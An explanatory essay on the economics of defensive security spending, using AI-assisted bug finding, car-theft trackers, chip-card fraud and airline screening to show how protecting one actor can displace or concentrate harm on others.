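# When defensive AI investments protect one actor but leave the surrounding system to fail

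## The problem and the ideas needed to follow it

Organisations pay for most of their own protection against cyberattack, and AI developers pay for most of the safeguards on their own products. AI has made some of this spending far more productive, which has revived an old question in economics about whether protection that each actor buys for itself makes society safer. Such protection may instead leave the overall danger unchanged, shift it to others, or combine many small dangers into a larger one. The question applies to firms, AI laboratories and states, though most of the evidence so far comes from software security.

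In April 2026, Mozilla released a version of its Firefox web browser that fixed 271 vulnerabilities, which are software flaws an attacker could use. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) credits an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI developer Anthropic, with finding them. An older Anthropic model had already found 22 security flaws in the browser, and Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) counted 112 bug reports in two weeks. Mozilla could handle this work because its engineers worked around the clock from February, and it warns other teams that they may have to put everything else aside.

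In October the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the White House, began a six-month pilot in South Carolina that gives rural hospitals free help from firms such as Microsoft and Cisco. Starks (2026) writes in *National cyber director rolls out latest pilot in South Carolina* that these hospitals lack the resources of other critical infrastructure. The FBI ranked their sector as the top target for ransomware in 2025, and the sector reported 804 large breaches that year, affecting more than 140 million people. The office has not said what will happen when the pilot ends.

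The contrast is a little less sharp than it looks, because a hospital whose staff use Firefox gets Mozilla's repairs for free once somebody installs the update. But nobody at Mozilla is examining the hospital's patient records system, its ageing scanners or the network that connects them. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call such places "trailing-edge organizations": they run old software, have few security staff and install repairs late. They are not rare. In a British government survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 40 per cent had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

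AI has made this gap pressing since 2025 because the same models can find flaws for anyone who runs them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, confirmed that Anthropic's Mythos model could also carry out multi-stage network attacks on its own, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic at first gave the model only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Developers also train public models to refuse dangerous requests, but this restricts only their own customers.

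### Five terms

Private defence is spending by one firm, laboratory or state to protect itself or to limit its own products. A shopkeeper's steel shutter is one example, and a shopkeeper's rule against selling knives to children is another. A government that secures only its own ministries also counts, because "private" here refers to whom the spending is meant to serve.

An externality is a cost or benefit to others that the actor causing it does not pay for or get paid for. In *Economics*, a chapter of his *Security Engineering* (2020), Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist who helped found the economics of security, gives the example of a coal fire that warms its owner but leaves the neighbour with the smell and ash. Externalities can also be beneficial, as with published research, which everyone can use. Because the researcher captures only part of the value, Anderson reports,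 society does perhaps a quarter of the research that would be ideal.

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical study of how widely firms should deploy AI, writes the total expected damage to society from a security breach as (1 + e) · p · L, where p is the chance of a breach, L is the firm's own loss and e is the extra loss to outsiders as a fraction of L. Suppose the chance of a breach is one in ten, the firm would lose $10 million and outsiders would lose another $5 million. The firm then plans around an expected loss of $1 million, while the expected loss to everyone is $1.5 million. A firm that limits its use of AI for fear of a breach may therefore still deploy more of it than would be best for society.

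A public good benefits everyone whether or not they contribute to it, so voluntary contributions tend to provide too little of it. A street lamp lights the pavement even for a household that refused to help pay for it. That household is free riding, which means relying on protection that others provide. Parents also free ride when they skip a child's vaccination because enough other children are vaccinated.

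Some kinds of security are public goods, such as published knowledge of a flaw in widely used software or a warning about a new method of attack, but writers on cybersecurity often apply the term too broadly. *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity* (2026) treats all cybersecurity as a public good and concludes that private organisations systematically spend too little on it, just as families left to themselves would buy too few vaccinations. That conclusion holds for published flaws and warnings, but a firewall around one company's servers mostly benefits that company, which has every reason to pay for it. Whether the firewall also helps or harms other organisations depends on what the attackers do next.

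Displacement occurs when protecting one target moves the harm to another instead of preventing it. For example, a burglar who sees an alarm on one house moves on to the next.

### Where the inquiry comes from

Part of the theory comes from the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who imagined an island called Anarchia where each family maintains its own stretch of the flood wall. The sea comes in where the wall is lowest, so building the other stretches higher adds no protection. He compared this with a city under missile attack, where one good interceptor battery can save everybody and most people will gladly let somebody else build it. Protection is a public good in both places, but they need quite different arrangements to get enough of it. Hal Varian, an economist at Berkeley, later applied this reasoning to computer systems.

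The economics of security proper began around 2000 with a puzzle about cash machines. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Although the European banks could pass losses on to customers, they spent more on security than the American banks and suffered more fraud, as Anderson reported in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). Varian's explanation was that bank staff who knew complaints would go nowhere became lazy and careless. A comparison of a few countries cannot rule out other causes, but it does show that a security budget is a poor measure of how much security anyone gets.

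Anderson drew a general rule from cases like this one, that trouble is likely wherever the people who can protect a system are not the people who suffer when it fails. In Varian's example, the owner of a home computer might happily spend $100 to keep a virus off it, but would hardly spend $1 to stop it from taking part in an attack on Amazon. This choice is rational and involves no technical difficulty. Amazon bears the loss but cannot install software on a stranger's computer.

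Anderson recalls in *Security Economics* (2012) that only about 17 people came to hear the paper at a conference in December 2001. The following June, he and Varian held a workshop at Berkeley that brought the scattered work together, and researchers in the field date its start to that workshop.

### Storms and attackers

Much everyday thinking about protection comes from hazards that strike at random, such as storms. A householder who strengthens a roof does not put the neighbours at greater risk, and may even make them safer because fewer tiles fly about. Private defence against such hazards leaves other people's risk unchanged or reduces it, so an outsider's worst complaint is usually that they were left out.

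Attackers respond to what defenders do, which can change whether firms spend too little or too much on security. In earlier economic models of infections that spread from one victim to the next, firms spend too little because part of the benefit goes to their neighbours. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026), a game-theoretic study of AI in cybersecurity, argues that firms may spend too much on their own defences when an attacker picks the most rewarding target, because those defences divert some attacks to other firms. It also argues that firms spend too little on sharing the warning signs that would help all of them detect an attack. Bono proves his main results for one attacker and one defender and argues, without a proof, that they extend to many defenders, so the claim about overspending is a well-motivated conjecture.

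Because attackers choose their targets, a lack of past attacks is also a poor guide to future risk. A century without floods is evidence about a town's river, but a hospital that has never been attacked may only have been not worth the trouble. Murphy and Stone think that many trailing-edge organisations have been relying on not being worth attacking, and that until recently they were largely right to do so. Suppose an attack on a hospital takes $10,000 of skilled labour and brings in $4,000 on average, so nobody launches it. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the attack becomes profitable, although nothing about the hospital has changed.

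An attacker chooses the gap as well as the victim. Anderson illustrated this in 2001 with a product containing a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours of testing, on average, to come to light. An attacker with 1,000 hours a year finds about one flaw. A defender with ten million hours finds thousands, and still has probably missed the one that the attacker found. (Anderson put the defender's chance of having found it at 10 per cent. His own figures give about 1 per cent, which makes the point stronger.)

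Mozilla believes that AI is about to end this imbalance, because software has a finite number of flaws and machines can now find them cheaply. That may well be true for Mozilla, but the argument depends on the defender being able to both find and fix the flaws. The South Carolina hospitals are in the pilot because they are short of the resources to do this.

### Three claims and three tests

People who worry about private defence tend to conflate three claims. The mildest is that outsiders gain nothing. If a bank uses AI to fix security flaws in software that only the bank runs, a rural hospital is as exposed as before. This may be unfair and a reason to subsidise the hospital, but the bank has not harmed it.

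A stronger claim is that the defence makes outsiders worse off. This needs a mechanism, and the obvious one is displacement. Suppose a burglar robs one of two shops each year, chosen by a coin toss. The first shop has $120 in the till and the second has $80, so their expected losses are $60 and $40. If the first shop fits a shutter, the burglar always robs the second, whose expected loss doubles to $80. The total expected loss still falls, from $100 to $80. The first shop would pay up to $60 for a shutter that saves the two shops together only $20, which is a simple example of Bono's overspending.

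The third claim is that the whole system becomes more likely to fail at once, even if no attack is diverted. Imagine ten hospitals, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of a shutdown in a given year. On average one closes each year, and the chance that all ten close together is one in ten billion. Now all ten buy the same security product. Each hospital's risk drops to one in fifty, but all the remaining risk comes from the product failing, which would shut down every hospital at once. The average number of shutdowns falls from one a year to one every five years, and every hospital can truthfully report that it is safer. But the chance of losing all ten together has risen to one in fifty. A region can send patients elsewhere when one hospital closes, but not when they all do. Insurers noticed this problem early. *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) lists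 attacks that exploit a flaw in a system many firms share among the reasons cyber-insurance was slow to grow.

Each claim calls for its own evidence, so three tests apply to every kind of private defence:

- Does total harm fall, once the cost of the defence itself is counted?
- Does harm to outsiders rise?
- Does the chance of a very large failure rise?

An investment can pass one test and fail another. The shutter reduces total theft but harms the neighbour. The shared product reduces average harm and harms no outsider in an ordinary year, but it makes a regional disaster possible. Mozilla's repairs seem to do well on the first two tests because everyone who updates Firefox benefits, although a published repair can also help attackers target people who have not installed it.

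All three tests compare the world with the defence to the world without it, which is harder than comparing this year with last year. Attacks on hospitals could rise because attacking has become cheaper, regardless of what banks spend on their own defences. The 804 breaches in American health care in 2025 show how exposed the sector was, but not whether anyone else's defences sent the attackers there. Testing that requires cases in which some targets gained protection, others nearby did not, and somebody counted what happened to both.

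## How protecting one target sends attackers to another

A deliberately unfavorable example shows how much harm displacement can do. Ten firms face one attacker, who hits one firm each month and costs it 100. If no firm has protection, the attacker picks at random, so each firm expects to lose 10 a month. In this example, protection costs a firm 8 a month and never stops an attack. It only makes the attacker prefer firms without it.

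The first firm to buy pays 8 to avoid an expected loss of 10, and so gains 2. The attacker still takes 100 a month, but now from the other nine firms, whose expected loss rises to about 11.1 each. They have a stronger reason to buy than the first firm had, and each further purchase strengthens it for the firms that still haven't bought.

| Firms with protection | Expected loss of each firm without it | Total monthly cost to all ten |
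|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 11.1 | 108 |
| 5 | 20 | 140 |
| 9 | 100 | 172 |
| 10 | none left | 180 |

Once nine firms have bought protection, the tenth faces a certain loss of 100, so it will pay 8 to avoid that. When all ten are protected, the attacker has no reason to prefer any of them and picks at random again. Each firm still expects to lose 10, as it did at the start, but now also pays 8 for protection, so the total cost to the ten firms rises from 100 to 180. No firm can gain by cancelling its protection alone, because it would save 8 but become the certain victim and lose 100.

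Real protection does stop some attacks. If a fraction f of attacks still succeeds when every firm has protection, the total monthly cost is 80 + 100f. This is less than the original 100 only when f is below 0.2, so the protection must stop more than 80 per cent of attacks to save money overall. A product that stops half of all attacks would cost the ten firms 130 in total, even though each firm was right to buy it. One that stops 90 per cent would bring the total down to 90.

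The share of attacks that protection must stop to be worth buying depends on its price. Ten firms paying 8 each spend 80 to deal with a loss of 100, so protection must stop more than four-fifths of the attacks. If AI brought the price down to 2, they would spend 20, and protection would have to stop just over a fifth. Cheaper defence makes this waste less likely, even if attackers still choose the weakest firm.

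The example also assumes that the attacker can see which firms are protected and will strike once a month regardless. An attacker who cannot tell which firms are protected has no reason to switch targets, and one who finds the best targets protected may commit fewer crimes overall.

### Why firms can spend too much

*Network security and contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2016) gives the general theory. It splits the effect of a firm's security spending into an own effect, which benefits the firm, and an externality, which falls on others. In the ten-firm example, the first buyer's own effect is a saving of 10, and the externality is an extra loss of 10 spread over the other nine. The two cancel out, so the ten firms together are worse off by the 8 spent on protection.

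Each firm chooses a security level q, which is the chance that it withstands an attack that reaches it. If P is the chance that an attack reaches it, the firm's risk is (1 − q) × P. With q at 0.5 and P at 0.2, its risk is 0.1, and raising q to 0.75 halves that. The firm's choice also changes P for other firms, and this externality can raise or lower their risk depending on how attacks arrive.

If attacks strike at random and then spread from firm to firm, a secure firm blocks a path to its neighbours and makes them less likely to be infected. In the earlier models of infection, firms spend too little on security because they are not rewarded for protecting their neighbours.

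An attacker who chooses where to strike pushes P the other way. In the working-paper version, *Network Security and Contagion* (2013), by Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, the attacker sees every firm's security level and then chooses each firm's probability of being targeted. Those probabilities add up to one, so a firm that lowers its own probability raises the others'.

Suppose two unconnected firms each have a 0.5 chance of stopping an attack (q), and the attacker is equally likely to pick either. Each firm's risk of a successful attack is then 0.25. One firm raises its q to 0.75, and the attacker now picks it only three times in ten. Its risk falls to 0.075, while its neighbour's rises to 0.35. The firm that spent the money has cut its own risk by 0.175, but the combined risk has fallen by only 0.075, from 0.5 to 0.425. The firm is therefore willing to pay more for the improvement than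 it is worth to the two firms together.

Acemoglu and colleagues call the result an arms race, and in the simplest version spending never settles. If two unconnected firms are equally secure and the attacker can choose between them at no cost, either firm can avoid the attack by spending slightly more than the other. Once ahead, it can cut back and still be the safer of the two, and the race starts again.

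In their model, firms facing an attacker who chooses targets can spend too much or too little on protection, depending on how much effort the attacker needs to learn how well each firm is protected. When this takes little enough effort, the attacker can aim precisely, and firms in a symmetric network spend too much. When it takes a lot, the attacker spreads its attempts almost evenly, so attacks look nearly random and firms again spend too little. If AI makes it easy to examine thousands of companies for weaknesses, as seems likely, it moves the world towards the overspending case, though the theory does not show how far.

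### Private defence and shared detection

Bono instead asks whether an extra unit of AI helps an attacker or a defender more. The "adversarial discount" of his title is the part of a defence's value that disappears as attackers adapt to it. A firm that becomes good at detecting intruders gives them a reason to invest in evasion, and the more detection it deploys, the more they gain by learning to defeat it.

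Bono compares the two sides before either has invested in AI with the ratio

R0 = αN^ρ / [δ0 · s · (1 + γ(N − 1))]

in which a value above 1 means that the attacker's first unit of AI has more effect on the chance of a breach than the defender's first unit. The symbols are:

- α, how much that first unit of AI strengthens an attack;
- N, the number of attack surfaces, meaning separate ways into one organisation, such as its email, its laptops and its cloud accounts;
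- ρ, how thinly the defender's monitoring capacity spreads as surfaces multiply, from 0 (no thinning) to 1 (each of ten surfaces gets a tenth);
- δ0, how effective the defender's AI is before the attacker adapts to it;
- s, the breadth of warning signals that the defender can process;
- γ, how far a signal on one surface helps detection on the others, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully).

With α = 1, δ0 · s = 2, N = 10 and ρ = 1, R0 is 10/2 = 5 if the firm's email and cloud teams share nothing (γ = 0), which heavily favours the attacker. If every signal helps everywhere (γ = 1), R0 falls to 10/20 = 0.5, the same as if the firm had only one surface to defend. Full sharing therefore cancels the disadvantage of being large and complicated. Neither side has the advantage when γ is about 0.44. The firm can make these gains by using what its existing detectors find more effectively, without improving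 the detectors themselves.

The ratio measures what one more unit of effort achieves. It does not predict who wins, which also depends on what each side pays for its AI. Bono also treats γ as given and leaves out the cost of raising it, for example by merging two departments' databases.

In Bono's model, N counts the ways into a single organisation, not the number of organisations. When he turns to a population of firms, he argues without the formal model. He assumes that the attacker chooses the firm with the highest expected payoff (the value of a successful breach multiplied by its probability), which need not be the weakest firm. For example, a bank might yield $2 million with a 5 per cent chance of success, and a clinic $150,000 with a 40 per cent chance. The bank is then worth $100,000 to the attacker and the clinic $60,000. If the bank halves the chance of a successful breach, it is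 worth only $50,000, and the attacker chooses the clinic instead.

Bono uses this reasoning to claim that firms overspend on their own defences in a zero-sum contest for position, though he admits he has not derived the claim for the case of many defenders. He argues for more shared detection because some attack campaigns become visible only when somebody combines warning signs from many organisations, yet a firm that contributes its signs receives only a small part of the benefit.

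The case for shared detection is safer than the claim that private defence is zero-sum, because it relies only on the ordinary logic of public goods. Private defence is exactly zero-sum in the ten-firm example, where every attack that one firm avoids lands on another. If only a quarter of avoided attacks landed elsewhere, private defence would mostly prevent attacks, as its buyers hope. Modelling can't determine this fraction, so it has to be measured.

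Attackers can also switch methods while keeping the same target. Bono argues that a firm which links its security signals well makes elaborate, many-sided attacks unattractive, because each extra step gives the intruder away. An ordinary criminal may then move on, but a government that badly wants something inside that firm will probably try a simpler approach.

### The same car tracker in two countries

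Lojack is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police or the company switch it on remotely and follow its signal. Economists have studied Lojack in the United States and Mexico, and found that it had opposite effects in the two countries on car owners who did not have it.

Lojack is a hidden tracker, and American thieves could not tell which cars had it. It therefore did nothing to stop a thief from taking the particular car it was in, and any fall in thefts benefited drivers in general. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that car theft fell sharply in central cities after Lojack arrived and fell less in the rest of the state. Other crime did not change appreciably, which counts against the idea that thieves took up burglary instead.

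The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997) estimates that every three Lojack trackers installed in central cities prevent one car theft a year. After Lojack was introduced, theft rates fell by 50 per cent in Boston, 35 per cent in Newark and almost 20 per cent in Los Angeles and Long Beach, although other changes in those cities may also have affected the rates. Thefts probably fell because stealing cars became riskier. Thefts of equipped cars were three times as likely to end in an arrest, and in Los Angeles the trackers led to the break-up of 53 workshops that stripped stolen cars for parts.

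Owners recovered 95 per cent of stolen cars that had a Lojack, against roughly 60 per cent of stolen cars overall, and their average loss was about $1,000 instead of $4,000. But Ayres and Levitt estimated that buyers received less than a tenth of the total benefit. In high-crime areas, one more device could be worth as much as 15 times its cost to society. Far too few people bought one, because most of the benefit went to others.

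In Mexico, Ford had an exclusive agreement to install the tracking device free of charge in certain new models in four states, beginning with the Windstar minivan in Jalisco in 2001. Ford's dealers advertised this in the local press, so a thief who saw a recent Windstar in Guadalajara knew it had a tracker. In the other states, the same model sold at the same price without one.

Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, studied Lojack's effects using Mexican insurers' records of every theft reported to them from 1999 to 2004. He compared each group of cars with its own past, allowing for the trend in each state. If thieves had moved to unprotected states, a direct comparison between protected and unprotected states would have counted the extra thefts as evidence that Lojack worked.

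The risk of theft for the equipped cars fell by 48 per cent, or about 119 thefts a year from a baseline of 247. In the states without Lojack, thefts of the same Ford models rose by about 22 a year, from 42, so roughly 18 per cent of the prevented thefts had moved there. The programme reduced theft overall but left some car owners in those states worse off. These figures do not account for the cost of the trackers.

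Those outsiders were a small group, but their risk rose by about half on average, and by 156 per cent in the states within 320 kilometres of the protected area. Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear increase for other makes of car, nearby or far away. His explanation is that thieves were supplying a market in spare parts. A customer who needs a Windstar gearbox can't use one from a Volkswagen, so the thieves looked for Windstars in places where nobody was tracking them.

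The 18 per cent figure is less precise than it looks because it counts only the displacement that he could measure clearly. For other makes of car in the states without Lojack, he estimates an extra 42 thefts a year with a standard error of 49, so the true change could be zero or an increase large enough to cancel the gain. For other makes in the protected states, he estimates 298 fewer thefts, with an even wider margin of error. The programme covered few cars, so even an effect that is large for them is hard to detect among several thousand other thefts. Convictions for theft in general rose by about 10 per cent in the protected states, which could mean that the police were catching more car thieves or that some car thieves had turned to other kinds of stealing.

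Even so, partial displacement changes the result for the ten firms. If only 18 per cent of avoided losses fall on other firms, the first firm to buy protection saves 10 and the other nine lose 1.8 between them. The group saves 8.2 from protection that costs 8, so the purchase is no longer a waste, though the net gain is only 0.2.

Gonzalez-Navarro attributes the opposite externalities in the two countries to whether thieves could tell which cars had the device. The two studies also differ in many other ways, including the police, the market for parts and the decade, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of visibility. But a detail in the Mexican data supports him. After the first year, owners had to pay around $100 a year to keep the service, and only 60 per cent did. Thieves could tell which models had come with the device, but not which cars' service had lapsed. The reduction in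 theft was 51 per cent in the first year and 44 per cent in the second, so the owners who stopped paying seem to have kept most of the protection.

Hidden defences benefit neighbours but are harder to sell. The American arrangement kept the trackers secret, and few people bought them. The Mexican arrangement put them in every new car of the chosen models, because Ford hoped that a visible advantage would sell more cars. Ford's market shares did not rise, and it cancelled the programme in 2006. The tracker company then began selling to anyone in the country, which should have made the externality positive again.

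Computer security has both visible and hidden defences. A firm that advertises its security product encourages attackers to choose another target, while monitoring that intruders cannot detect in advance makes every break-in riskier, including those at firms without monitoring. But hidden monitoring may deter intruders less than Lojack's hidden trackers deterred car thieves. Lojack led to arrests and closed the workshops that bought from thieves, whereas an intruder working from another country may lose only a few hours' work if discovered.

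### Card fraud after the chip

Payment cards are a closer parallel to computer security, and the displacement was larger. For decades a card carried its details on a magnetic stripe, which anyone with cheap equipment could copy. A chip card produces a new code for each purchase, so a copied code is useless. But the chip doesn't protect purchases made online, by telephone, or in a shop that still reads the stripe.

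Britain introduced chip cards with a PIN between October 2003 and early 2006. Fraud with lost and stolen cards soon fell, but losses on remote purchases rose from £183 million in 2005 to £328 million in 2008, according to *The U.S. Adoption of Computer-Chip Payment Cards* (Sullivan 2013). Losses on counterfeit cards, which the chip was meant to prevent, also rose, from £97 million to £170 million. The new cards still had a magnetic stripe so that they would work everywhere, and criminals copied the stripe and used the copies abroad.

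Chip cards worked well inside Britain. *Chip-and-PIN* (King, 2012) reports that counterfeit fraud there fell from £46 million in 2006 to £17 million in 2010. Much of the remaining fraud on British cards took place in countries that had not switched to chip cards. The United States' share of foreign losses on British cards rose from 14 per cent in 2005 to 23 per cent in 2010, by which time no European country was among the top five.

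The Netherlands shows what this could mean for a country that was slow to change its cards. Dutch card fraud was so low in 2005 that banks saw no business case for the chip, and they planned to replace their equipment over eight years. While neighbouring countries converted, the fraud rate on Dutch debit cards rose from less than 0.01 per cent of spending to more than 0.03 per cent in 2009. Sullivan puts the losses from copied cards at €2.5 million in 2005 and over €35 million in 2009. The banks then sped up the replacement. Other causes, such as better copying equipment, cannot be ruled out from one country's history, but the timing fits displacement, and King interprets it that way.

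Fraud also shifted within countries. Canada converted its credit cards to chips faster than its debit cards, and debit fraud jumped from 104 million Canadian dollars in 2008 to 142 million in 2009 before falling as conversion advanced. King (2019) found in *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment* that Australia's new rules reached shops two or three years before they reached cash machines. Counterfeit fraud rose in the meantime, then fell after the rules reached cash machines, and in 2017 it was at its lowest level since the conversion began.

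The rise in total fraud overstates how much was displaced, because people were also buying far more online, which would have brought some extra fraud anyway. Card fraud in Britain grew from £365 million in 2010 to £566 million in 2017, but it fell slightly as a share of spending, from £7.40 to £7.00 in every £10,000. The shift to remote purchases lasted, and they made up about 72 per cent of losses by 2017.

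British card fraud fell once the places it had moved to were protected too. It peaked at £610 million in 2008 and was down to £341 million by 2011. Sullivan attributes the fall to other European countries adopting the chip, which made the copied stripes harder to use, and to more British online shops asking customers for a password through a system called 3D Secure. In one survey, the share of online merchants accepting 3D Secure rose from 25 per cent in 2007 to at least 59 per cent in 2011.

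American experience is harder to fit into the pattern, because remote fraud was already growing before the conversion to chip cards, and the chip does not seem to have sped it up. The conversion began in earnest in October 2015, when the card networks made shops without chip readers liable for certain frauds. King reports that between 2015 and 2016, in-person fraud across all American cards fell from $12.20 to $9.30 per $10,000 of spending, while remote fraud rose from $15.50 to $18.70. Those figures appear to fit the pattern closely, but Fumiko Hayashi, an economist at the Kansas City Fed, followed debit cards for longer and found no sudden change. On the large networks such as Visa and Mastercard, the remote fraud rate rose by $2.60 per $10,000 in the two years before the conversion, and by about $2 in each of the following two-year periods, to 2017 and to 2019.

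Hayashi suggests two explanations. American banks and shops already had fairly good tools against remote fraud by 2015, so it was a less attractive alternative than it had been in Britain a decade earlier. Criminals also had less reason to move away from in-person fraud, because the new defence stopped little of it. American cards kept the stripe, and the large networks did not require a PIN. In a companion study for the Kansas City Fed, she found that in-person debit fraud on those networks rose from $10.10 per $10,000 in 2017 to $14.90 in 2021, while on the networks that traditionally use a PIN it fell from $6.50 to $3.70.

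The same study shows that losses can also be displaced without criminals doing anything differently. Under the new liability rules, banks' losses from in-person fraud on the large networks fell while shops' losses rose. By 2021, shops were losing $7.90 per $10,000 and banks $4.30. A bank looking only at its own accounts would have judged the conversion a success and missed the shops' higher losses.

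Since 2020, European law has generally required a second proof of identity for electronic payments. According to Banque de France's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025), which presents data from the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where no such law applies. This comparison does not show whether fraud moved to merchants outside the area, some of which would have been risky under any rules.

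Fraudsters have also turned from the payment system to the people who use it. Losses on bank transfers in the area reached €2.2 billion in 2024, up 16 per cent in a year. Customers bore about 85 per cent of these losses, mainly because fraudsters had tricked them into sending the money. A second identity check doesn't prevent this, because the real customer completes it willingly. The harm has shifted to customers, who have the least expertise and, usually, the least money.

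### Smaller organisations

Criminals may have moved to small hospitals and firms because big companies bought better defences, as the attacker moved from the bank to the clinic. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is consistent with this explanation but does not establish it.

American health care had 804 large breaches in 2025, but that total does not show why they happened. It also covers the whole sector, including large hospital groups, so it cannot show whether attackers are choosing smaller victims than before.

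A rising share of small victims would not show that better defences elsewhere had pushed attacks onto them. Suppose that criminals carry out 100 successful attacks a year, 60 on large organisations and 40 on small ones. In one future, large organisations improve their defences and halve the successful attacks against them to 30. Two thirds of the avoided attacks move to small organisations, which now suffer 60. In another future, nobody's defences change, but AI makes attacks on small organisations so cheap that their number triples to 120. Small organisations make up two thirds of the victims in both futures, but better defences elsewhere caused the increase only in the first. Total successful attacks fall by 10 per cent in the first future and rise by 80 per cent in the second.

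In Murphy and Stone's account, cheap AI labour has made hospitals and other late adopters worth attacking for the first time. This is the second future, and it doesn't require attackers to be displaced from other targets. Displacement and cheap labour can also work together, since an attacker who has just lost a good target will be more interested in a poor one that has become cheap to attack.

Debit card data allow a rough comparison of fraud at small and large banks. Pulse, an American payment network, publishes an average remote fraud rate that gives every bank equal weight. It rose from $26.10 per $10,000 in 2019 to $41.60 in 2023. Hayashi's rate for the large networks, which gives every dollar equal weight, was around $21 in 2019. One would expect this gap if smaller banks suffered more fraud. But the two figures cover different groups of banks, and Hayashi's series ends in 2021, so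 the comparison cannot show whether smaller banks have been falling further behind, let alone whether larger banks' defences were the reason.

The card and car evidence makes it plausible that hardening elsewhere causes attacks on small organisations, but this has not been demonstrated. A convincing test would resemble the one in Mexico. It would follow similar small organisations in places where their larger neighbours received new defences early or late, and count attacks on both groups instead of comparing shares. It would also need to record failed attempts, because if an attacker gives up on a bank and then breaches a clinic, a list of breaches shows only the clinic.

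## Connected systems: weak members and shared products

A burglar can move from one shop to the next even if the shops are unconnected. But many organisations share networks, suppliers and software, so trouble at one can spread to others that no attacker chose. In such a system, a firm that protects itself usually protects the others too, and firms often spend too little on protection.

### Whose effort counts

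Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, took over from Hirshleifer three ways in which individual efforts can combine:

- Total effort: safety depends on the sum. If several companies rely on the same open-source library, every hour that any of them spends testing it helps to find flaws.
- Weakest link: safety depends on the lowest effort. On a network where one stolen password opens every machine, the company with the most careless staff sets the level for all.
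- Best shot: safety depends on the highest effort. Once somebody has written a good repair for a flaw in shared software, the less good attempts add nothing.

A small example shows which firm ends up doing the work. Two firms depend on one system. While it works, it is worth $20 million to firm A and $5 million to firm B. It fails with probability e^(−x), where x is the effort that counts, and each unit of effort costs the firm that makes it $1 million. A firm deciding alone will add effort until the probability of failure falls to the cost of a unit divided by the system's value to that firm, which is 5 per cent (1/20) for A and 20 per cent (1/5) for B.

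| How efforts combine | Who does the work | Chance of failure if each firm decides alone | Chance of failure that is best for the two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | A | 5% | 4% |
| Best shot | A | 5% | 4% |
| Weakest link | Both, at B's level | 20% | 8% |

When protection depends on the members' total effort or on the single best effort ("best shot"), A brings the chance of failure below the level at which B would have acted, so B free rides and does nothing. The result is still close to the best one. Varian proves that in these cases the member with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work. This may be the wrong member, since another might have done the same work at lower cost.

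The two firms lose most in the weakest-link case. A gains nothing by making more effort than B, so both stop at 20 per cent. If both did enough to reach 8 per cent, A would be about $1.5 million better off and B about $0.3 million worse off. A could therefore pay B $0.5 million to do more, and both would gain.

Varian also concludes that adding members with different costs makes total-effort systems more reliable and weakest-link systems less reliable, because a larger group is likely to contain both somebody more committed and somebody less committed than anyone in the smaller one. If all the members are identical, they want the same level of effort, so the weakest link need not cause any shortfall. But they may still settle below that level, since nobody gains by doing more than the others. Varian simply assumes that they will reach the best of the possible outcomes.

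Most real systems are mixtures. Finding the flaws in a browser depends mostly on the total effort of everyone looking, and writing each repair depends on the single best attempt (the "best shot"). But if a company's staff must install the repair themselves, its network may be only as safe as the last unrepaired laptop.

### The unscreened bag

In *Interdependent Security*, Heal and Kunreuther (2004) trace the bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 to a bag that terrorists checked in at Malta with an airline that had minimal security. The bag changed planes in Frankfurt and London. Nobody inspected it at either airport, because staff assumed it had been inspected in Malta.

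Economists call a situation interdependent security when an actor's risk depends on its neighbours' precautions as well as its own. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) uses the example of two airlines that exchange passengers. Each can pay a cost c to screen the bags it checks in, and each loses L if a bomb explodes on one of its planes. An airline that doesn't screen faces a probability p of a bomb from its own check-in desks. If the other airline doesn't screen, it also faces a probability q of a bomb in a transferred bag. Screening eliminates the first risk but doesn't reduce the second, because there is no time to check transferred bags again.

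If the neighbour screens, screening saves an airline pL, so it is worth buying whenever its cost c is below pL. If the neighbour doesn't screen, a transferred bomb will destroy the plane with probability q whether or not the airline checked its own bags, so screening is worth only p(1−q)L.

With p = 0.2, q = 0.3, L = 100 and c = 17, the first threshold is 20 and the second is 14. The cost of 17 lies between them, and each airline's expected cost depends on both choices:

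| | Neighbour screens | Neighbour does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| Airline screens | 17 | 17 + 30 = 47 |
| Airline does not screen | 20 | 20 + 0.8 × 30 = 44 |

(The 0.8 is there because a transferred bomb only matters if the airline's own bags have not already destroyed the plane.)

Two outcomes are stable. If both airlines screen, each pays 17, and neither wants to stop, because its cost would rise to 20. If neither screens, each expects to lose 44, and neither wants to start alone, because its cost would rise to 47. Both would much prefer that both screen, but an airline that expects the other not to screen does better by not screening either.

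A promise from the neighbour is enough to solve the problem at this price, but it would not be if screening cost 30. Both airlines would still be better off if both screened, at 30 each instead of 44, but each would do better still by not screening and expecting to lose 20 while its neighbour paid. If screening cost less than 14, each airline would screen whatever the other did. Whether a meeting at which everybody agrees to invest achieves anything therefore depends on the price of protection.

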